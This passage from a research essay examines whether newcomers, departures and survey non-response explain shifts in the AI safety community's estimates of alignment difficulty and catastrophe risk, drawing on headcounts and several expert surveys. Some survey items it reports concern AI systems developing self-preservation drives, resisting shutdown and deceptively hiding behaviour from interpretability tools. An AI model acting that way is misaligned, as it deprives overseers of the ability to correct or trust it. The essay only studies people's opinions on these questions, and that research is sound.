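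The non-technical count is even less certain. A reader of the 2022 post, *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers*, proposed corrections that would have cut its figure of 93 non-technical staff to about 55. From that base, the rise to 500 would be ninefold rather than fivefold. The technical share of the combined headcount fell from about three quarters in 2022 to a little over half in 2025. An average across "the AI safety community" therefore now includes far more policy staff, who may have good reasons to defer to others on the technical question.

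No headcount of the field for 2026 seems to exist. A review of hiring in the field that spring listed a reliable headcount among the figures its author wanted but couldn't find.

### How the answer depends on the boundary

A much wider definition of the community would include everyone who publishes safety-related research. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research group at Georgetown University, uses a model to find safety-related articles across the whole scientific literature. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports about 45,000 such articles between 2018 and 2023, around 2% of all AI research, with 312% growth over the period. Under this definition, the change in membership is partly geographical. According to ETO's *AI safety*, articles with an American author rose 66% between 2019 and 2024, while articles with a Chinese author rose 365%, a shift that the headcount of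 organisations would barely show.

At the other extreme, a natural definition of the community is the people who contribute to LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where the older community argued out most of its positions. Nobody seems to have published a yearly count of these forums' alignment contributors. The large database described in *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* covers papers, and a way to add forum and blog posts was still being worked out.

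There is no count of people who call themselves alignment researchers. The closest figure is for AI governance, a neighbouring field. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* reports that the number of researchers using the label "AI governance" on their Google Scholar profiles grew from 45 in 2022 to over 300 by 2025.

The table compares the measures that have a start and an end. The last column gives the share of newcomers at the end, which is 1 − 1/g if a group grows by a factor of g and nobody leaves. For papers, this assumes that the number of people grew by the same factor as the number of papers.

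| What is counted | Period | Growth | Implied share of newcomers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical staff, 2025 list throughout | 2022–2025 | 1.6-fold | 36% |
| Technical staff, original estimates | 2022–2025 | 2-fold | 50% |
| Non-technical staff | 2022–2025 | 5-fold | 80% |
| "AI governance" profiles on Google Scholar | 2022–2025 | about 7-fold | 85% |
| Safety papers at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | 2022–2025 | 15.5-fold | 94% |
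| Safety-related articles, widest definition | 2018–2023 | about 4-fold | 76% |

Growth is fastest under definitions of intermediate breadth, which include authors at mainstream conferences who took up a subject that had hardly appeared there before. It is slower under the widest definition because that definition includes a large body of older work on topics such as robustness, so it started from a bigger base.

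These differences change the size of the composition effect. If newcomers average 20 points below existing members, a 36% share of newcomers lowers the mean by about 7 points, and a 94% share lowers it by almost 19. With that gap, new members could account for a 15-point fall in an average that covers conference authors, but not in an average of staff at safety organisations.

The definition of the community therefore has to match the group each survey sampled. Bensinger's 2021 survey went to people at a handful of named organisations, so organisation headcounts are the closest guide to how the respondents to a repeat survey would have changed. ESPAI samples authors at leading AI conferences, so the relevant figure is safety's share of all papers. That share is 8%, which is too small for the growth of safety research alone to have moved the survey's average much.

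### What is known about the newcomers

Growth figures show little about where new members came from. The best data on this come from training programmes, above all MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced alignment researchers for about three months. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that the programme has had 446 fellows over four years and that about 80% of alumni now work in AI safety or security. That would be around 350 people, more than half the number on the 2025 list of technical staff, although many presumably work at places the list doesn't cover.

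Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the median age of MATS fellows was 27, that 20% had no bachelor's degree and that about 15% already had a PhD. An earlier survey of past participants, *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, found that the highest degree was a bachelor's for 40%, a master's for 40% and a PhD for 20%. The figures aren't comparable over time, because alumni have had longer to finish their degrees. In both groups, only a minority had the training of a typical professor or industrial research scientist when they arrived.

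Many fellows are students and young engineers, rather than established machine-learning researchers who changed subject or laboratory staff assigned to safety. They may have had few settled views on alignment before they joined, and they learned the field from people already working in it. Their numbers are growing quickly. The hiring review from spring 2026 forecast that 2,000 to 2,500 people would finish research fellowships of this kind that year. Even if most of them never get a job in the field, they could soon outnumber the staff of every organisation on the 2025 list.

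The evidence on the other routes is thinner:

- **Laboratories.** Anthropic runs its own fellowship, in which fellows have studied, for example, how one model can pass a trait to another through apparently unrelated training data. Companies don't generally publish the size of their safety teams, let alone the backgrounds of the people in them.
- **Governments.** The UK's AI Security Institute dates from 2023 and already has the largest entry on the 2025 technical list, with 50 staff, or about one in twelve. Among non-technical organisations, the European AI Office has 50 staff as well.
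- **Universities.** The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 applications for 14 places, 35% more applications than in 2025. Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the conference data, appears in the acknowledgements of 120 of the roughly 2,300 safety papers. Most academic work on safety therefore has no visible connection to the funders that built the older community.

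This evidence doesn't provide a profile of the community, and several numbers needed for the composition argument don't seem to be public. There is no yearly breakdown of members by highest degree, previous field or previous employer. Nobody has published the share of alignment researchers who first worked in mainstream machine learning, or how that share has changed. Nobody has counted laboratory safety staff consistently over time, and the available headcounts rarely record when each person joined the community, so we can't use them to distinguish existing members who moved to Anthropic from newcomers hired there.

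Some of these gaps look fairly easy to close, because conference records name authors and most authors have earlier publications. A researcher could find the year in which each contributor to the 2,328 safety papers first wrote about safety, and check what they had worked on before. This would show when people joined and from which fields, for at least one definition of the community. It would still miss people who publish only on forums or not at all, many of whom belong to the old core.

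## How far the groups differ in their estimates

Newcomers can change the average only if their answers differ from those of people already in the community. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by publishing a comparison of how long-standing researchers and recent arrivals answer the same question about alignment. Existing surveys compare other groups, such as academics with engineers, or AI researchers with professional forecasters, and most ask about catastrophe rather than difficulty. Several are also out of date, because they were conducted between 2021 and 2023 and much of today's community joined later.

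### The old core disagreed with itself

*“Existential risk from AI” survey results* reports Bensinger's May 2021 survey, the best record of what existing members of the community thought. About 117 people received the survey and 44 answered. It asked about a drastic loss of the future's value, in one question from too little technical safety research and in the other from misaligned systems. Twenty-seven respondents named an employer, and five of them worked at MIRI.

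| Respondents | Too little research: mean | Too little research: median | Misaligned systems: mean | Misaligned systems: median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI (5) | 70% | 80% | 80% | 70% |
| Other named employers (22) | 19% | 10% | 28% | 26% |
| Everyone (44) | 30% | 20% | 40% | 30% |

The gap between MIRI and the other named employers is just over 50 points on both questions, far more than any other survey has found between groups, but the MIRI figures come from only five people. Their mean of 80% and median of 70% on misaligned systems are possible together only if all five answered about 60% or more and two of them about 90% or more. Few sets of answers meet those conditions, so one of the figures may be wrong.

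Given the overall mean, the 17 people who named no employer must have averaged about 33% on the research question. If none of them worked at MIRI, everyone outside it averaged 25%, and the gap narrows to 45 points. Bensinger also warned that some respondents knew that he worked at MIRI and that he thought the risk was high, which could have influenced their answers.

Outside MIRI, the old core was often fairly optimistic. Bensinger's notes mention six respondents from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which belonged to the early community as much as MIRI did. On the research question, five of them said 10% or very close to it, and the sixth said 20%. The old core's average therefore depended heavily on how many MIRI staff it included. Among the 27 respondents with a named employer, including the five from MIRI raised the mean from 19% to 28%. If the survey were repeated without MIRI's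 staff, the mean would drop by more than nine points even if everyone else gave the same answers.

In 2017, Bensinger estimated that at least 80% of the safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim close to his research question. In 2021, only 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers who named one of those organisations did so, or 58%. He thought the shortfall partly reflected changes in the field since 2017, but that his 2017 estimate might also have been wrong. Nobody ran the survey in 2017, so there is no way to tell how much each explanation contributed.

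The answers also depended on how people read the questions. One respondent put 50% on misaligned systems but said the figure would be more like 15% on the most plausible narrow reading. Another would have gone from 56% to 38% by taking the wording literally. These shifts of 35 and 18 points are larger than most of the gaps other surveys have found between groups.

### How the wider field rates the chance of catastrophe

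Many entrants come from mainstream machine learning, where estimates are much lower. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome was 9%, while the mean answer to Bensinger's question to the alignment community about misaligned systems was 40%. Part of this gap comes from the questions. Bensinger's respondents could count any drastic loss of potential, while the ESPAI question gave human extinction as its example of an extremely bad outcome.

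Comparisons within a single survey avoid that problem. In 2022, Karger and colleagues ran a forecasting tournament, whose results Grace and colleagues cite. They asked participants to estimate the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The participants were 88 superforecasters (generalists with a strong forecasting record), 59 specialists in AI, nuclear weapons or biological risks, and 15 general experts on existential risk. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters, 2% among nuclear and biological experts, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among existential-risk experts.

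When the groups' shares of a community change, the effect on its average estimate depends on the gap between the groups in percentage points. The existential-risk experts, probably the closest of these groups to the old alignment community, had a median more than 12 times the superforecasters', but the gap was only 4.4 points. The gap between the existential-risk experts and the AI experts was less than two points. The 95% intervals for those two medians were 1.9% to 14% and 0.49% to 10%, respectively, so the tournament data can't establish that these two groups differed.

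Surveys of only academics found mixed views. In 2022, 36% of 327 researchers who had published at computational-linguistics conferences agreed that AI decisions could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of 216 computer science professors surveyed in 2023, 72% were somewhat or extremely optimistic about where AI would end up, and 17% were pessimistic. Someone who joins the alignment community from a university could therefore easily be either worried or optimistic about AI.

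Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)*, compared academics, industry staff and AI safety researchers. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 took part. They rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated, the safety researchers averaged 1.57, the academics 3.27 and the industry staff 3.57.

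However, the safety group seems to have had only seven people, since each of its averages is a multiple of one seventh (1.57 is 11/7). By the same test, there were 14 industry respondents. Two or three unusual people could have changed either group's averages a good deal.

The latest figures on catastrophe come from the ninth wave of LEAP, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports experts' estimates of the chance that an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 kills, within five years, more than 10% of the people alive. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. This eight-point difference, among the same experts, is nearly double the widest gap between groups in the 2022 tournament. Two groups could therefore give noticeably different estimates of catastrophe just because one expects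 faster progress.

The post gives a single median for all experts, though they come from quite different backgrounds. In an earlier wave, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), more than half of the 277 experts were economists (60) or worked at policy think tanks (97), while 63 were computer scientists and 57 worked in industry. There seems to be no published breakdown of the risk forecasts by type of expert, so we can't yet tell whether LEAP's computer scientists are more worried than its economists.

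In 2026, superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% to an AI-driven event by 2050 that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk had been far below those of the AI experts. The two questions are too different to show a trend, but the results suggest that which group is more pessimistic depends on how bad the outcome is.

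### Questions closer to difficulty

Changes in membership shift the average estimate of alignment difficulty only if the groups also differ in their estimates, and there is much less evidence on whether they do. ESPAI asks researchers how hard the alignment problem, as Stuart Russell describes it, is compared with other problems in AI. Grace and colleagues break down some of the answers about catastrophe by employer, region and seniority, but not the answers about difficulty. They have posted their anonymised data, so someone could probably break down the difficulty answers without a new survey.

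Some statements in Field's survey address the technical problem more directly than others. In the table, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means systems that are better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics.

| Statement (1 = strongly disagree, 5 = strongly agree) | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
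| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |

Safety researchers differ from the other two groups by up to two points on whether the risks are overstated, but by only about a third of a point on whether advanced systems will develop a drive to preserve themselves. The self-preservation statement is probably the closest of the five to the older community's technical argument for why alignment is hard, and most respondents who took a side agreed with it.

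The larger disagreements concern other terms in the formula for catastrophe. Someone who thinks AGI is far away will give a low value to B, the chance that anyone builds it in time. Someone who thinks people can always switch off a misbehaving system will give a low value to H, the chance that misalignment leads to disaster. A reliable off-switch would also make alignment less difficult, because developers could shut down a faulty system and try again. But if these seven safety researchers are typical, a good part of the gap in p(doom) between them and the rest of the field has little to do with F, the chance that nobody has a workable alignment method.

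Field describes two clusters of belief. People in the first see AI as a controllable tool, tend to agree that the risks are overstated and that we can turn systems off, and want AGI sooner. People in the second see AI as an uncontrollable agent, expect self-preservation drives to emerge, and want more precaution. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning systems off, while those who never want anyone to build it averaged 1.8. This difference is about as large as the one between academics and safety researchers.

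The clusters may be looser than their labels suggest, since Field linked beliefs with correlations as low as 0.25. But if opinion does fall into two camps, a group's mean estimate could be one that few of its members hold.

The only recent comparison on a technical question gave the opposite result to the one usually expected. In the summer of 2026, Compassion Aligned Machine Learning (CaML), which works on making AI systems compassionate towards all sentient beings, asked a panel of 14 researchers and readers of the Effective Altruism Forum about the same statements. CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* reports that 84% of the forum voters agreed that deceptive AI systems will be able to hide unwanted behaviour from interpretability tools. The panel's average agreement was only +0.4 on a scale from −5 to +5. One panellist thought models would not actively resist these tools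 if reasonable precautions were taken.

The forum was more pessimistic than the panel of specialists about a tool that matters for alignment, but the panel is a poor stand-in for alignment researchers. One commenter noted that about five of its 14 members work mainly on animal welfare or digital minds and two more concentrate on suffering, and CaML accepted the criticism. The two groups differed most on whether the next unit of effort should go to risks of astronomical suffering ahead of existential risks. The panel averaged +1.2 and the forum −1.2, a gap that may simply reflect whom CaML invited.

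The polls were also loosely worded. When CaML published them, one reader declined to answer because his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on the definitions. The panel's average of +0.4 on the interpretability question could also easily have been below zero or above one, because the standard deviation was 2.6 among 14 people. The poll is weak evidence that newcomers are more pessimistic than specialists, but it's a good reason not to assume they are less pessimistic.

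### Where the gaps come from

Groups can differ in their estimates because of where people work, how they trained, how old they are or how much they have thought about alignment difficulty. Which of these causes a difference affects the composition argument, because new members bring some of these characteristics with them and may acquire others after they join.

The sector someone works in seems to matter little. In ESPAI, academic and industry researchers both gave a median 5% chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe. In Field's survey, the two groups differed by less than half a point on each of the nine statements. An influx of industry researchers would therefore affect an average much as an influx of academics would, as long as both groups are typical of their sector.

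Estimates can differ greatly by employer, as the MIRI figures show. An organisation that grew up around an argument is likely to attract people who accept it. People's choice of employer could also affect estimates on the safety teams at AI companies. Their staff might be more worried than other engineers because they chose safety work, or less worried because they chose to work for a company that builds the systems. The surveys can't settle this because none of Bensinger's respondents named DeepMind as their employer, and Field's industry group includes anyone who works as an engineer or researcher in AI or a related field.

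Most of the evidence on training concerns where people studied. In ESPAI, the median estimate for extinction or a similar catastrophe was 10% among researchers with an undergraduate degree from Asia and 5% among those with one from North America or Europe. But on the broader question about the long-run impact of AI, the median for an extremely bad outcome was 5% in every region, so the difference may depend on the wording. If the difference is real, the rapid growth of Chinese safety research would raise the average estimate, whereas newcomers are usually thought to lower it.

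Age and experience have a small effect. Grace and colleagues give the share of respondents who put at least 5% on an extremely bad outcome:

- 58% of all respondents
- 54% of those with five or more years in their current field
- 51% of those with ten or more years
- 48% of those with twenty or more years

They conclude that seniority has little effect. In AI research at large, veterans are slightly less worried than their colleagues, which is the reverse of the pattern people usually imagine in the alignment community. However, time in AI research is different from time in the alignment community, and a professor who takes up alignment after twenty years in AI is still a newcomer to alignment.

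How much someone has thought about the subject makes a clearer difference, though the size is uncertain. ESPAI respondents who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9% on the extinction question, and those who had thought little gave a median of 5%. Another table in the same appendix shows a much wider gap, with 71% of those who had thought a lot and 34% of those who had thought little putting more than 10% on an extremely bad outcome.

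Those percentages can't be right as labelled. The pooled figure is 58%, which is the share of all respondents who gave at least 5%. Only 38% gave 10% or more. In the next table, the median for people who had thought more is 5%, which is impossible if 71% of them answered above 10%. The four-point gap in medians is the safer figure.

Grace and colleagues suggest that thinking about AI risk may make people more worried, or that worried people may think about it more, and don't choose between the two. Field leans towards the first explanation and argues that some people are sceptical because they don't know the alignment literature. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always turn AI systems off, compared with 41% of the others. But the links are weak. Respondents more familiar with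 "instrumental convergence" (the idea that AI systems with very different goals would seek the same things, such as self-preservation) tended to be less likely to believe that the risks are overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief.

Field also tested the first explanation in an experiment. Participants rated the statements before and after reading one of four passages: Russell on alignment, Bill Joy on dangerous technologies, Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, or, as a baseline, a WIRED article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Concern rose slightly, but the data weren't strong enough to show that the readings had any effect. The experiment is modest evidence at best, because reading one short passage may not have the same effect as working beside alignment researchers for a year. Still, it makes it less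 likely that sceptics only need to have the argument explained to them once.

If worry leads people to alignment, a machine-learning researcher who takes it up is probably more worried than the colleagues who stay behind. Field's sample is consistent with this. Most of the safety researchers in it had taken part in the ERA fellowship in Cambridge, which paid for the survey, so many were presumably new to safety research. Yet they firmly rejected the claim that the risks are overstated, as one would expect MIRI's staff to do. Fellowships attract people who already take the risk seriously and then place them among existing members, so newcomers who arrive this way may hardly differ from those members.

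### A rough size for the gap

These figures allow only a rough estimate of the gap between incumbents and entrants. The 2021 community gave a mean of 30% or 40%, depending on the question, and ordinary AI researchers in 2023 gave 9%, a difference of 21 or 31 points. The true gap is probably smaller, because people who join are more worried than their former colleagues and because Bensinger's questions covered milder outcomes. The 2021 medians were 20% and 30%, against 9% for AI researchers who had thought a lot about the risk, a smaller gap of 11 or 21 points. Estimates from the fellows in Field's sample and the staff of the Future of Humanity Institute suggest that the gap could be close to zero.

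A reasonable guess is that entrants' answers to a question about catastrophe are 0 to 20 points lower than incumbents'. The gap could be smaller on the difficulty of alignment itself, since Field's groups nearly agreed about self-preservation drives and the CaML poll does not show which group is more pessimistic.

The resulting fall in the mean is the newcomers' share of the group multiplied by this gap. The share and the gap should use the same boundary of the community, because both depend on how widely someone draws it. Staff of safety organisations have often come through fellowships, and incumbents hired many of them. Most people who wrote recent safety papers for the big conferences have no visible tie to the older organisations, so their estimates are likely to differ more from those of incumbents. The shares in this table are implied by each group's growth from 2022 to 2025, and the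 gaps are judgements based on the surveys above.

| Who counts as the community | Share of newcomers | Plausible gap | Fall in the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical staff at safety organisations | 36–50% | 0–10 points | 0–5 points |
| Authors of safety papers at three leading conferences | 94% | 10–20 points | 9–19 points |

If the mean estimate among staff started at 30%, newcomers alone would bring it no lower than 25%. Among conference authors, a mean of 30% could fall to between 11% and 21% without anyone changing their mind. An observed fall of ten points would therefore be strong evidence that staff had changed their minds, but almost no evidence that conference authors had.

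The same calculation applies to departures, and the result again depends on who is counted. MIRI's respondents were about 51 points above the others on the research question. They made up almost a fifth of the people who named an employer, so losing them would have lowered that group's mean by more than nine points. But on the 2025 list of safety organisations, MIRI's technical research accounts for less than 3% of the technical staff at organisations that existed by the end of 2022. In a survey that sampled all those staff evenly, the end of that research in 2024 would have lowered the average by little more than one point.

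## Who enters, who leaves and who answers

The gap of roughly 0 to 20 points between entrants and incumbents comes from people who were in the field at the time of a survey and chose to answer it. People choose whether to join the alignment community, whether to stay and whether to answer a survey, and writers often call all three choices "selection". Each choice can shift an average without anyone changing their mind, but they don't all shift it in the same direction.

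| Filter | Whom it favours | Likely effect on the average difficulty estimate | Data that would show it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entry | People more worried than their old colleagues, though perhaps less worried than incumbents | Usually down | Applicants' estimates from before they join |
| Exit | People who think the problem is hard but worth working on | Up if optimists leave, down if those who have lost hope leave | Leavers' estimates from before they left |
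| Response | People with spare time or a strong interest | Either way | Opinions of people who ignored the survey, or at least facts about their careers |

### Who joins

Researchers who move into alignment are probably more worried than the colleagues they leave, and ESPAI's 2023 answers give an idea of how much more. Respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a mean probability of 9%, with 38% of them answering at least 10% and another 20% answering between 5% and 10%. If only the most worried 38% ever considered alignment work, and a random selection of them moved, the movers' mean would be between about 13% and 24%. (The upper figure assumes that everyone else answered 0%, the lower one that everyone else answered as high as their bracket allows.) These movers would be among the most worried people in machine learning, but they could still lower the average of a community like Bensinger's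 2021 respondents, whose means were 30% and 40% on somewhat broader questions.

How worried someone has to be to enter the field can change over time. Fifteen years ago, alignment offered few jobs and little prestige, so people probably entered mainly out of conviction. Today a researcher can take a safety post at a large company because the work is interesting and well paid. That would make recent entrants less worried than earlier ones, although a frightening incident could attract people who are more worried than existing researchers. No published data show which has happened.

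The audience for a book talk at Harvard in March 2026 is an extreme case of self-selection. Soares, now MIRI's president, was speaking about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin and Soares (2026) report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that 89 of the roughly 180 attendees answered the same questions before and after the event. Before the talk, their median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similar disempowerment was in the 40–60% band, and the mean was 50.5%. AI researchers who answered a very similar question in ESPAI's 2023 round gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

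Some of that difference comes from how the question was asked. Kestin and Soares told the audience to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded, and Greenblatt's estimates show how much that assumption can matter. They also had people choose from ranges instead of filling in a blank. In addition, more than two years of AI progress had passed since ESPAI. A second question allows a cleaner comparison because earlier polls used identical wording. Before the talk, 93% of the audience agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024 and 70% of American voters in 2023.

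People who knew the subject well and people who barely knew it arrived with similar estimates of the risk. This suggests that a strong entry filter can select newcomers whose views are much like those of veterans. If so, even a large influx would hardly move the average. But only ten people in the matched group called themselves experts, too few to rule out a moderate difference.

### Who leaves

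Departures by optimists such as Garriga-Alonso raise the average difficulty estimate among those who remain. People who decide that the problem is hopeless also have a reason to leave, but their departures are harder to see because some of them only change the kind of work they do. MIRI ended its technical research in 2024, and its president now argues in public that nobody should build superintelligence. He would no longer qualify for a survey of technical alignment staff, though he would still qualify for one of everyone concerned with alignment.

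If optimists and pessimists leave at similar rates, the average barely moves. For example, a group of 100 researchers might include 20 who put the chance of failure at 95%, 60 who put it at 50% and 20 who put it at 5%. If half of each extreme group leaves, the mean is still 50%, but the standard deviation (a measure of how spread out the estimates are) falls from 28.5 to 22.5 points. An observer might take this for growing agreement. A mean or median alone can't reveal such exits.

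There is almost no evidence on how the opinions of people who leave differ from those of people who stay. Roughly 90 of MATS's 446 fellows don't work in AI safety or security, but nobody seems to have asked them for their views on alignment. Many people leave for reasons unrelated to their opinions, such as an organisation closing or a grant running out. To measure how departures shift the average, a surveyor would need estimates that people gave before they left, because people who have quit may describe their earlier views in a way that justifies the decision.

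Sceptics sometimes add that the people who stay have a stake in the answer, since their jobs depend on the risk being high. The same argument applies in reverse to staff at AI companies, whose employers profit if the public thinks the risk is low. Incentives could explain high and low estimates equally well, so the argument doesn't help much without evidence that individuals' answers changed with their incentives.

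### Whether newcomers keep their views

The composition effect lasts only if newcomers keep the views they arrived with. Sociologists use the word socialisation for the process in which newcomers take on the views of the group they join. A simple model shows how much it could matter. Let q be the share of members who joined in the past year, g the gap between a new arrival's estimate and that of the old core, and c the fraction of the remaining gap that each newcomer closes every year. If nobody leaves and the old core doesn't change its mind, then in year t the community's average is below the core's by:

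Dₜ = q × g + (1 − q) × (1 − c) × Dₜ₋₁

The first term is the effect of this year's arrivals, and the second is what remains of earlier ones. Suppose the community doubles in three years, as the headcounts of technical staff suggest. Steady growth at that rate makes q about 21%. With a gap of 10 points, the average after three years is 5 points lower if newcomers never change their minds, and 3.2 points lower if they close half the remaining gap every year. In the second case, if the field kept growing at the same rate, the fall would level off at about 3.4 points. The average would start to recover only when growth slowed, so an average that has stayed low for years in a growing field doesn't show that newcomers have kept their views.

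Fellowships are a natural place to look for socialisation because newcomers spend months beside experienced researchers, but nobody seems to have published fellows' estimates from before and after a programme. Field surveyed the ERA fellows only after they had joined, so they may have already been worried about AI when they arrived or become worried during the fellowship.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the staff of frontier laboratories that it would lead to explosive growth. Laboratory staff may have come to expect explosive growth because of what they saw at work, or people who already expected it may have been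 keener to join a laboratory. A single round of interviews can't distinguish between these explanations, and the disagreement was about the speed of progress rather than the difficulty of alignment.

At the Harvard event, the same people did answer twice, though only about an hour apart. The audience heard a 13-minute talk, then 35 minutes of discussion in which Kestin raised counterarguments, then questions. The mean estimate rose by 6 points, and most of the increase came from people who had known less about the subject.

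| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Mean change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is evidence that newcomers change their views more easily than veterans do. The two groups started level and ended apart, with the less experienced people more worried, so it isn't evidence that they converge. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may have learned more from the counterarguments, such as that language models could be easier to align because they learn from human data. The fall among experts comes from only two people, so it could easily be chance.

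The rise among newcomers may not last. People who have just listened to an author may feel some pressure to agree with him, even in an anonymous poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if people who weren't persuaded were more likely to leave early, the matched group overstates the effect. Field's reading experiment found no clear effect, perhaps because people who choose to attend a talk on extinction are more open to persuasion than people who answer an email.

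Newcomers might also move towards a view the community doesn't hold. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024), in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, asked about 125 alignment researchers for their own opinions and their guesses about everyone else's. Most didn't expect AGI within five years but thought their colleagues did. Newcomers who adjusted to what they took to be the consensus would have ended up with shorter timelines than the typical member.

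A fellowship could test the third premise with fairly little effort by asking all applicants, including those it later rejects, for a difficulty estimate when they apply and again a year later. It could measure the entry filter by comparing the first answers with those of incumbents. If successful applicants then moved further towards the incumbents' view than rejected applicants did, that would suggest socialisation. Without such data, it seems fairest to assume that some newcomers probably become more worried after they join, which would make the composition effect among staff smaller than their arrival alone implies.

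### Who ignores surveys

Few researchers have tried to find out what non-respondents think, but Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom did when they surveyed AI experts in 2012 and 2013. According to *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), they worried that people who thought human-level machine intelligence was unlikely or a confused idea would refuse to take part. One conference speaker wrote, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random and pressed them by personal email, and three replied. The three didn't expect human-level machines unusually late, but that is too few replies to settle much, and the question was about dates rather than risk.

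Other surveyors have compared respondents with non-respondents using public information. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports the first ESPAI round, compares 406 respondents with 399 non-respondents. The non-respondents had more citations (about 4,500 on average, against 2,700) and more years in the field (11.1 against 8.6). *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 20% response rate (524 of 2,652 people) for a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers and finds no worrying sign of bias. *Skilled and Mobile* (2021), which seems to draw on the same survey, adds that respondents had published less influential work and were more likely to be academics. It describes the academic skew as common in surveys of AI talent.

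People who ignore these surveys tend to be senior or to work in industry. This matters little among AI researchers, because neither seniority nor sector has much effect on their estimates of catastrophe. It could matter more in the alignment community, where the busiest senior people are often incumbents. Suppose half the community are newcomers, their estimates are 10 points lower than incumbents', and they are twice as likely to answer a survey. They would then be two thirds of the respondents, and the reported mean would be 1.7 points too low. If newcomers' response rate rose relative to incumbents' between two surveys, the average would fall even if the membership stayed the same.

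### The dispute over ESPAI's respondents

ESPAI made the best-documented attempt to limit response bias. In 2023, 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working email addresses responded, a rate of 15%. Critics suspect that researchers who worry about extinction were keener to take part and so inflated the estimates of risk. AI Impacts, the research project behind ESPAI, has ties to the AI safety community, and some recipients would have recognised the names on the invitation. The critics also suggest that unconcerned respondents may have dropped out when they reached the questions about extinction.

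AI Impacts' *FAQ*, by Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answers these points. The invitation described the subject as "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. Grace and her colleagues wrote to every author they could reach at six leading venues, offered $50 and sent reminders. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Another 492 people opened the survey and left without answering anything, but they were only 15% of those who opened it, and the survey didn't mention extinction until the third page. In 2022 Grace also tried different logos and affiliations on the invitation, including MIRI's, and saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she says it wasn't a careful experiment.

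She concedes that AI safety researchers are probably overrepresented, but argues that there are too few of them to matter. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, and almost anyone who works on AI safety would be in that group. People who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little" are unlikely to have taken the survey out of passion for it, and they gave a median probability of 5% for extinction or similar disempowerment, the same as respondents overall.

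That reply convincingly answers the charge that committed worriers produced the 5% median. Even the mean would not change much if they had responded at the same rate as everyone else. If the 10.3% were three times as likely to respond and gave a mean of 40%, like Bensinger's respondents in 2021, equal response rates would have reduced their share of the sample to under 4% and the overall mean from 16.2% to about 14.5%.

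A milder and more widespread bias is harder to rule out. In the 2023 round, 58% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome and 42% gave less. If 17% of the more worried researchers answered the survey and only 13% of the less worried, the two groups would be about equally common among the people invited, and a wider gap in response rates would put the true median below 5%. Gaps of this size are common. Grace and colleagues compared 369 respondents with 589 non-respondents and found that industry staff were 61% as common among respondents, and women 66%. Authors with over 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited.

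None of those three differences seems to have raised the risk estimates much, and correcting for a fourth would raise them. People with an Asian background were 84% as likely to respond as others, and respondents who had studied in Asia gave higher estimates. The invitation didn't reveal the subject, so people's opinions about risk probably had little effect on whether they responded. These are good reasons to think the true median is near 5%, but comparing careers can't show what non-respondents believe.

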